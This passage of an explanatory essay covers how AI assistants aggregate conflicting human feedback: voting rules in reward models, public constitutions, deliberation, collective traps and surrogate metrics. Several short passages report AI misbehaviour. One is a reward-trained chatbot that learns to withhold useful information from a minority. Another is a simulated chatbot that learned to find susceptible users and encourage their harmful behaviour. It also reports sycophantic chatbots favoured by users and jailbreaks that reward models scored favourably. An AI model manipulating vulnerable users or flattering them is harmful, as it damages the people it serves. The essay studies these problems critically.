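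Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer replies that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the scores of the 80% who are well off by 0.1 points each and raises the others' scores by 2 points each. The mean rises by 0.32, but users prefer the reply without the mention by 80 to 20, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. In the same way, the warmer assistant would win by 95 to 5 even if the five users who were worse off with it each fell from 7 to 2 on the ten-point scale.

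With more than two replies, the Borda count captures some information about how strongly people feel. It effectively replaces each person's valuation of a reply with its percentile among all the replies, which usually shrinks extreme values. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that favoring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the mean from comparisons alone, however many there are. The Borda count and the mean rank replies in the same order under some conditions, such as when disagreement between raters acts like the same random noise for every reply.

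The Borda count also depends on which other replies are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that takes the user's side, and 40% prefer one that explains her friend's view. With only these two replies, the first wins. The developer then adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the second reply, which everyone ranks just below the original. The first reply still beats each rival 60% of the time, for an average of 0.60. The second beats the first 40% of the time and its own paraphrase every time, for an average of 0.70, so it now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the two original replies. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but a developer then has to decide how close two replies must be to count as similar.

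Real training differs from the theorem's ideal conditions. A reward model must score replies it has never seen, so it can't set each reply's score independently. Halpern and colleagues report constructed cases in which such a model ranks a reply below another that every rater likes less. Many developers also reduce the raters' answers to a majority verdict before training, which produces a different rule, the Copeland rule. It ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

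A developer who wants to favour the worse off needs more than one comparison from each rater. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The means are equal, but a rule that gives weight to equality ranks the first reply higher. With one comparison per rater, the developer can't tell a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split between strong opposite preferences, because each reply wins half the time in both. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under fairly mild assumptions.

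Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a more cautious rule on a dataset in which some raters judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all the ratings scored a harmful reply higher than a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies). The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each reply and judged the reply by the bottom of its range. With this model, the harmful reply scored higher for 13.4% of the jailbreaks, while accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Judging a reply by the standard on which it does worst resembles maximin. But the experiment combined two standards, and nobody has shown that the method would protect a minority of users.

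### Pluralism, and personalisation within limits

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their rule openly. They propose using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to determine who gives feedback, what kind they give and how developers combine it. Developers can use the theory to check which properties a rule has, such as whether near-copies of an option can change the result, but not to decide how many small gains should outweigh one large loss.

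Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to preserve disagreement that the reward model would average out. They distinguish three aims. An *Overton* pluralist model presents the range of reasonable answers, a *steerable* one can adopt a particular perspective on request, and a *distributional* one gives each answer about as often as people in a population do. These aims suit questions such as whether a country should introduce a basic income, but they fit personal advice less well, because a lonely user gains nothing from getting the type of reply most other people like. They also require the developer to say whose views the model should reflect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists several papers that define a pluralist aim without specifying which people it refers to.

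Personalisation could avoid some conflicts. If the company could give the warmer assistant only to the 95 users who benefit, the mean would rise by 0.095 and nobody would lose. More realistically, suppose the company has software that recognises four of the five vulnerable users but also wrongly flags a tenth of the others, and everyone flagged keeps the old version. The mean then rises by about 0.07, or by about 0.06 with losses counted double. The launch is now justified under both rules, which gave opposite results when everyone had to have the same version. Maximin may still rule it out because the software missed one vulnerable user.

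If the company decides who gets which version by users' ratings, it may repeat the result of Williams and colleagues' simulation, in which a chatbot learned to identify susceptible users and encourage their harmful behaviour. Letting users choose has a similar weakness, since more than half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three. Many people may also object to software that infers who is vulnerable. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that members of the public in India and the United States wanted agents suited to their culture, but preferred to be asked what they wanted rather than have the software infer it from their location or language.

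A reasonable compromise would be to let users adjust tone and perspective but give everyone the same minimum protection. It would also forbid the system to use momentary approval to learn which users will tolerate less protection. Some limits must also protect people other than the user.

### Who chooses the rule

Voting can't fully settle who should choose the rule, because a vote needs a rule of its own. Companies now make the choice, sometimes with public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let the public write the principles for a language model.

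The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive ones.

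To avoid simple majority rule, the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The score of a statement s was the product of the shares of each group G that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = Π_G P(agree | G, s)

A statement with 95% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.29, while one with 75% in both scores 0.56. The effective threshold was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in both groups. The researchers took 95 distinct ideas from the top of the list, merged those that overlapped and reworded them as instructions. About half the concepts matched those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

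Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and people who talked to both models found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Its answers to political surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The experiment showed that public input need not make a model less capable. The researchers didn't directly test whether the model followed its principles, and they left it to resolve conflicts between them.

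*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. But it protects only minorities that the software recognises as groups. If the five users harmed by the warmer assistant all voted against it and were spread evenly across both groups, the proposal would score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and pass easily. The proposal would score zero if those five users formed their own group.

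Later exercises have reached more countries. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. A model's rankings of the same replies, based on OpenAI's Model Spec, matched the participants' rankings about 80% of the time. The differences mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these differences to draft changes to the Spec, but its internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, and the company didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

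*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of the reasons behind these rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, many of which conflict, and the core version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context, and the core version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

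They also tested the criteria on new replies. They combined the participants' rankings by averaging each reply's position, which is the Borda count again. The core criteria matched this combined ranking in 76% of comparisons but an individual's ranking in only a little over 60%, which gives an idea of how much disagreement a combined ranking hides. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models also systematically under-represent minority views, and that they vary with the order of the contributions.

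Others want to take the decision away from companies. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would study AI for three months and then choose three model constitutions. Developers would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

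### Present opinions and lasting interests

One objection to all of these exercises is that participants express their present opinions, which may not match anyone's lasting interests. The public constitution lends some support to this objection, because one of its principles is that the model should choose the most friendly reply. A friendly assistant doesn't have to flatter people, but nobody told the voters how a year with a very friendly assistant might affect them. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in its own work. Its participants judged replies without weighing one principle against another, and it says that future work should give people more time to deliberate.

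Political scientists have developed methods for this, such as the Deliberative Poll. A representative sample of people answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, puts questions to experts and then answers again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a poll held in November 2025 with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. A yes-or-no survey would not have recorded this condition. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation held a month earlier in the United States that also used control groups, which help to separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion.

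Deliberation can also make votes easier to combine. Using data from earlier Deliberative Polls, Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion tended to bring people closer to arranging the options along a single shared line. People can then still disagree about which option is best, but majority votes are less likely to form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Deliberative panels bring people's answers closer to informed preferences, but participants can only learn what somebody already knows, and very little is known about the effects of using an assistant for years. Their considered opinions may also fade after the panel ends, which organisers could check by interviewing them again six months later. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that norms of good deliberation, such as giving reasons and hearing every side, can conflict with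 people's revealed preference for validation. A panel might therefore endorse an assistant that its members would rate poorly when they used it.

The objection is stronger against asking people which replies are good for them than against asking how to treat winners and losers. Long trials should settle which replies are good for people. To decide how to treat winners and losers, a panel could consider the warmer assistant without knowing who will be harmed, so that each member faces a 95% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 5% chance of losing 1.5. The economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment of this kind to argue for the mean, and Rawls used one to argue for protecting the worst off, so the method doesn't guarantee a particular answer. But it lets members give an informed answer without predicting their own feelings. Organisers should describe the choice both as gains and as losses,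 since the wording may affect the result.

People who have already been harmed also know things that a briefing can't fully convey. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, argues that the public has important things to say about its experiences with AI, and that collecting them as evaluations could influence decisions. Random selection alone may not bring these experiences into every discussion. If 5% of users are harmed, a randomly selected council of 100 will include five of them on average, but about 60% of ten-person discussion groups will have none. Organisers could deliberately recruit more harmed users and still weight the final votes to match the population.

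## When what serves each user harms the group

The warmer assistant helped 95 users and harmed five, so the company had to choose between them. A product can also leave everyone worse off without such a conflict, because each person gains from their own use but loses more from everyone else's.

Suppose a tool gives each person who uses it 3 points of well-being, but each person's use also lowers the well-being of everyone in a group of 100, including the user, by 0.05 points. Using the tool leaves a person 3 − 0.05 = 2.95 points better off than not using it, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, each gains 3 points and loses 100 × 0.05 = 5, a net loss of 2. They would all be better off if the tool didn't exist, yet anyone who gave it up alone would drop from −2 to −4.95.

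The harm is easy to overlook early on. With ten users, each user gains 2.5 points and each of the other 90 people loses only half a point. Once more than 60 people use the tool, even the users are worse off than they would be if nobody used it.

A trial that compares users with non-users in the same group will miss this loss. Other people's use harms both equally, so the harm cancels out and the trial shows a benefit of 3 points per user. Over 100 people, that looks like a gain of 300 points, when the group has lost 200. The tool would still pass under a more protective aggregation rule, such as maximin or a floor, because no individual effect in the data is negative. Letting people opt out wouldn't prevent the loss either, since each person gains by staying in. The developer makes the mistake before aggregating, by measuring each person's benefit while holding everyone else's use fixed.

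### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. In the published data, 600 evaluators rated 293 stories, most reading six each. They found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar to each other. Ratings of single stories can't measure what readers lose when they keep meeting the same plot.

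The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* quotes the researchers' warning that writers who learn that AI ideas improve their ratings have a reason to use AI more, which may further reduce the novelty of stories as a whole. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma. It also cites an analysis of 67.9 million research papers in which scientists who used AI did better individually while research as a whole narrowed. The analysis is observational, and scientists who used AI may have preferred the same data-rich topics anyway.

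Later experiments have mostly confirmed the loss of variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that work people produced with AI was less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33), or 0.66 without one outlying study. Both figures are several times larger than most effects of chatbots on well-being, though the loss varied a great deal between experiments. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's did. GPT-4 wrote its essays by itself, so the ratio may overstate how much variety is lost when people only borrow ideas from it.

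The loss may come largely from giving everyone the same assistant. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI "personas", each with different instructions. The stories were as varied as those people wrote alone. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that when all adopters used the same AI agent, their work improved and took less effort, but collective variety fell as more people adopted it. More varied agents and closer back-and-forth with users preserved more of that variety.

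A developer, unlike any single writer, can therefore vary the suggestions across all its users at once, probably with little harm to any of them. These experiments measured how similar the texts were but not whether readers or writers were worse off, so it's unclear whether the harm to the group is closer to 5 or to 0.5.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar loss in what a community knows. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as one patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and, if she explains the solution on the forum Stack Overflow, helps others who run into the bug later. She tracks it down to fix her own system,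 because she gains almost nothing from what she adds to general knowledge.

The model represents the stock of general knowledge by its precision X, which is higher when people's beliefs about the shared facts are more accurate. Effort adds to the stock, and changes in the world make part of it obsolete:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ²

Here eₜ is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If Σ² is 0.1 and effort adds 5 in each period, the stock stays at 5. If effort then halves permanently, the stock sinks to about 3.9. In the model, it would sink further, because people with less general understanding also learn less from studying their own case, and so study less.

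The AI in the basic model gives advice about individual cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice becomes more accurate, people make less effort. How far the stock of general knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. If ε is below 4, the stock settles at a lower but positive level. If ε is above 4, the stock falls towards zero in any community that starts with too little knowledge, and in every community if the AI is accurate enough. The threshold is 4 because maintaining a small stock, X, takes effort in proportion to X², while people choose effort in proportion to X^(ε/2), which shrinks faster than X² when ε exceeds 4.

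Welfare in the model first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in very large communities, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is ε/(1 + ε) times the level that causes complete collapse. This fraction exceeds 80% wherever collapse is possible, so a regulator who aimed for the best accuracy would be working fairly close to the collapse level without knowing exactly where it was.

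These results depend on the strong assumptions that advice about a case has no value without general knowledge, that everyone is alike, and that each generation acts for only one period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlapping generations, which the model lacks, would change its conclusions about stability. AI systems can also create general knowledge, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge with the example of protein design. In an extension of the model where AI generates some knowledge of its own, the stock of knowledge still shrinks but doesn't vanish.

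In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) say the model's biggest gap is that no one has measured how strongly people's effort to learn responds to incentives. Economists' estimates of the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay are mostly well below 1, meaning that hours change by a much smaller percentage than pay. If learning responds similarly, AI would erode general knowledge without destroying it. But learning may be easier to skip than work, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

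The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi observe that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems that they do discuss in public. The decline supports the model's first step, that people share less when an AI answers their questions, but it is weak evidence for a collapse.

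### Apps that users would pay to remove

A product can also harm a group by making life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. With real money at stake, they asked college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate each app for four weeks, and then how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to deactivate it together. The table gives the results for more than 1,000 students, as reported in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

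| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, if only she gives it up | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, if the experimenters ask the others to give it up too | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, if everyone gives it up | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users together, if everyone gives it up | −$43 | −$9 |

In the first row, the alternative to using TikTok is being left out while others use it, whereas in the third it is a campus without the app. A typical survey would stop at the first row and conclude that TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users. The difference between the two rows, $55 + $24 = $79, is roughly what other people's use costs a student who stays off the app. Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using an app they wished did not exist.

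Students disagreed widely about the apps. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, so many others wanted to keep it. When the economists asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. Only 5% of respondents said the same of Maps, an app with no social side. The campus question covered four weeks, while the direct question covered the whole world permanently, but the gap between 60% and 33% for TikTok is still a reason not to rely on any single figure. The payments also reflect students' forecasts of life without the apps, and few of them can have experienced that at college.

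AI assistants could create a similar trap at work. Denton and colleagues warn that when AI lets people produce more, employers may come to expect the extra output, and the tool becomes necessary. An employee who gave it up alone would then fall behind, even if the whole office preferred the old pace. Researchers could test for this trap by asking a firm's staff Bursztyn and colleagues' questions.

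### Trials that can find the loss

Most trials of AI assign individuals at random. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people gave up AI for two weeks while their friends and coworkers kept using it. To detect a loss that affects everyone, researchers need to compare groups in which different shares of people use the tool. The table shows what they would find in groups of 100 like the one in the first example.

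| Share using the tool | Users' well-being | Non-users' well-being | Gap within the group | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 25% | 1.75 | −1.25 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 75% | −0.75 | −3.75 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 100% | −2 | – | – | −2 |

The gap within each group is always 3, so a trial inside a single group would produce the same favourable result at any level of use. The harm appears only in comparisons between groups.

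Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) used such a design to study job counselling in 235 French labour markets. They offered it to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible young job seekers in each area. Those offered counselling were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of others looking for the same jobs. A trial within one area would have counted those losses as part of the programme's benefit. Researchers could assign an assistant to schools or firms in the same way.

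Such trials need more participants than trials that randomize individuals, because people in the same group tend to resemble each other. The number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With 100 pupils per school and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 3. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would then take about 48 schools in each arm, or 4,800 pupils instead of 1,600. Including more pupils per school would reduce the number of schools needed, but not below 32 in each arm.

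The groups must also be fairly self-contained. A trial across schools could show how an assistant affects friendships among classmates, but not how it affects knowledge shared worldwide, such as Stack Overflow, because students at every school use the same site. To study losses on that scale, researchers have to compare countries or platforms that adopted AI at different times and try to rule out other causes.

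### Whose goals the system should serve

Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system is *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how it affects others. It is *socially aligned* if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommender to maximise engagement and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment. If he knows about it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but it fails at social alignment.

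Social alignment requires weighing the harms to others against the benefits, not removing every externality. People disagree about many of these trade-offs, so Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system never contradict choices on which society broadly agrees. This protects people from developers who impose their own idea of the common good, but it may not be enough to end a collective trap. TikTok would probably pass this test, since 40% of its users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment didn't want to pay to be rid of it.

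Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) proposes a more practical method. A company identifies the community that its system affects, chooses a measure of well-being with that community's help, and uses the measure to judge its managers, its algorithm or both. It then checks the results and adjusts. The method could reveal a collective trap if the company compared whole communities with and without the system. Comparing only heavy and light users within one community would repeat the original mistake.

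A platform can also choose the wrong measure. One of Stray's cases was Facebook, which changed its feed in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions". In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's own researchers had found the change rewarded outrage, which attracts many comments.

### Ranking for approval across divides

Polarisation is a plausible case of collective harm, because a hostile post may please its reader while making life worse for the people it attacks, and eventually for everyone who has to live with the resulting politics. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Huang and colleagues used roughly the same idea, group-aware consensus, for a public constitution.

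The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers changed the X feeds of 1,256 American users. Filtering out antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts made participants feel less negative about the other party, and showing more such posts had the opposite effect.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried a wider range of changes for longer. Their browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Each participant got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

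- Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.
- One added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Pooled together, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has recently grown in the United States every two and a half years. Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general. But their well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't measurably change.

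The trial only modestly supports bridging. Of the alternatives, only the one that also demoted outrage and the one that added news significantly reduced hostility individually. The two that only promoted constructive or broadly appealing posts had effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. The trial also had ten main outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. But earlier experiments had similar findings, which makes the drop in hostility more credible.

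The new rankings changed the time people spent on the platforms only slightly. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. However, they reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with the rankings that added news or featured posts that challenged stereotypes. A company that judged new rankings by users' reports alone would have rejected these two, although adding news was among the most effective ways to reduce hostility.

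Because the experiment assigned individual users to different feeds, it couldn't measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit, since users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and journalists and politicians would have more reason to write constructive ones. Those people might also learn to produce bland or misleading posts that score well. A platform could measure the overall effect by changing the feeds of whole cities or other largely separate networks.

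### Loyalty to the user

One reply to all these proposals is that an assistant owes loyalty to its user, and the law should deal with harm to other people. People tell a lawyer things they would hide from an official, because the lawyer is on their side. They might confide less in an assistant that weighed their request against the interests of strangers. The developer also has no mandate to decide how much those strangers should count, while lawmakers at least have to answer to voters.

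This division of labour also has a practical advantage, because a law binds every company. In the first example, an assistant that refused to take part in a collective trap would leave its user 2.95 points worse off, and she could switch to another assistant. A charge of 4.95 points for each use, equal to the total harm to the other 99 people, would make the tool unattractive to everyone and leave each person 2 points better off than if everyone used it. Bursztyn and colleagues consider taxes and broad restrictions, but think their findings most strongly support rules on features that make people afraid of being left out.

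Legal remedies can be crude, however. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy that follows from Acemoglu and colleagues' model: a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalised recommendations, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. It would also mean giving a patient worse advice than the technology allows, to prevent a danger that nobody has measured. A safer option in the model is to improve the public forums and open repositories where people pool what they learn. Variety among AI systems may also help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds in a related model that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

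The law also tends to lag, and it has difficulty with harms that result from millions of small, individually innocent acts. Korinek and Balwit argue that existing norms may not cover the new externalities AI makes possible, and that some new norms will have to apply to the systems themselves. Other professions also limit loyalty. A lawyer, for example, may not lie to the court for a client. An assistant can likewise take its user's side in a quarrel without flattering her into abandoning a friend.

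In a collective trap, loyalty to one user and loyalty to all of them lead to different actions. Each of the 100 people wants the tool, and each would also vote to remove it. A company that serves all of them can act on the wish to remove it in a way that no individual can, provided it has good evidence that they share that wish. If the remedy takes almost nothing away from each user, as is probably true of varied story ideas, the company can adopt it without being disloyal to anyone. If the remedy means refusing something that a user has good reason to want, she has much more reason to accept a decision by lawmakers than a rule written by the company.

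## Predicting slow outcomes from fast signals

To protect the few users whom a warmer assistant harms, a company must learn about the harm before it has to decide, usually within weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. The experts said a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but friendships and skills mostly change more slowly.

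Waiting and then asking people requires very large trials. Suppose a developer wants to detect a change of 0.05 points in life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2. The developer needs 25,600 answers in each arm of the trial, by the usual rule of thumb. If only 2% of users answer a survey six months later, each arm must include 1.28 million people. Few companies could test even one feature this way, and none could test thousands, so developers look for early signals that predict the later outcome, such as how often people return in the first two weeks.

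### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer trial may need years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so doctors often judge it by whether tumours shrink. Tumour size is then a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict a treatment's effect on a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction, in three steps:

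1. Take past data on people whose early signals and late outcomes are both on record, and estimate the average late outcome Y for each combination of signals s and background characteristics x. This estimate is the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Run the new experiment just long enough to measure the signals, and calculate μ for every participant in both arms.
3. Subtract the average μ in the control arm from the average in the treatment arm. The difference is the predicted long-term effect.

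If the relation is a straight line, the method amounts to multiplying each early effect by a weight from the past data and adding up the results:

Predicted effect = b₁Δs₁ + b₂Δs₂ + …

One of the paper's examples is a school policy on class size, with test scores as the signals and graduation as the outcome. Suppose that, in past data, an extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and an extra point in reading with a 0.6 point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the predicted effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points. The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are estimated from data, so nobody has to guess which score matters more.

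Besides random assignment, which an A/B test guarantees, the prediction is correct only if two strong assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* means the treatment affects the outcome only through the signals. Among pupils with the same scores and background, knowing who had been in a small class must not help predict who graduates. The assumption fails if small classes also make pupils more persistent and the tests don't measure persistence. *Comparability* means the relation between signals and outcome is the same in the past data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that a violation can't be detected from the two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome.

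They tested the method on a job-training programme in California for which they had nine years of results. They hid the Riverside site's long-term results and used data from three other sites to predict them from people's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters. The predictions came close to the programme's true effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that the index also accurately predicted a company's revenue over 18 months after the first month.

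In both cases, the signals included earlier measurements of the outcome itself, which was employment in one and revenue in the other. A developer would find it much harder to predict life satisfaction from visits to an app.

### A predicted gain that is really a loss

Suppose the developer of an assistant has matched users' activity with their later survey answers. For each extra day per week that people used the assistant, their life satisfaction six months later was 0.1 points higher, mostly because people came back when the assistant had helped them. The developer now tests a streak counter, which shows users how many days in a row they have opened the app. After two weeks, people with the counter use the assistant 0.4 more days a week than people without it. The surrogate index predicts a gain of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points in life satisfaction.

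But the extra visits come from habit. People open the app late at night to keep their streak, and each extra day of this kind lowers their life satisfaction by 0.125 points. The counter's true effect on life satisfaction is therefore 0.4 × (−0.125) = −0.05 points. Surrogacy fails because, among people who return equally often, those with the counter are worse off than those without it.

The developer would also be confident in the wrong answer. If days of use per week have a standard deviation of 2, the counter raises them by 0.2 standard deviations, which 400 people per arm are enough to detect. Detecting the real loss takes 25,600 survey answers per arm. Sigerson and colleagues warn that these predictions often have much narrower confidence intervals than direct measurements of the late outcome. The predictions' intervals account for chance but not for the possibility that the assumptions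 are false.

It can help to add a second signal, such as a sample of users' ratings of how worthwhile their visits were. In the past data, people who returned one more day a week rated their visits about 0.53 points higher. With both signals in the model, an extra day of use adds only 0.02 points to the prediction, and an extra point of rating adds 0.15. If the streak counter adds 0.4 days but lowers the rating by 0.2, the predicted effect becomes 0.4 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.022. This has the right sign, but it is less than half the true loss because neither signal measures the lost sleep. Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which clickbait advertisements attract clicks but not buyers. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

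Even the original relation between use and satisfaction may not be causal. People with more free time may use the app more and also be happier, in which case raising their use would not make them happier. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that such hidden causes can make the index overestimate long-term effects even when the whole effect passes through the signals. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for data with such hidden causes.

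A fast signal can also stop predicting a slow outcome because a company acts on the relation between them. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described "metric gaming". A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well as it did when people came back unprompted.

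### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run long experiments can avoid some of these problems by comparing the experiments' effects. For each experiment, it records how much the change moved an early signal and how much it later moved the outcome. If changes that raised worthwhile visits usually also raised satisfaction six months later, the link is less likely to come from differences between users. The workshop's participants broadly preferred this method for companies with enough experiments. The method requires at least as many long experiments as there are signals in the index, and many platforms have too few.

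Chance can make an early signal seem to predict a late outcome when it doesn't. If one group in an experiment happens to get keener users, both its early and late results will look good even when the change being tested did nothing. Companies can check for this by shuffling the records of who got which version, which removes any real effect, and seeing whether the early and late differences are still correlated. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't affect both.

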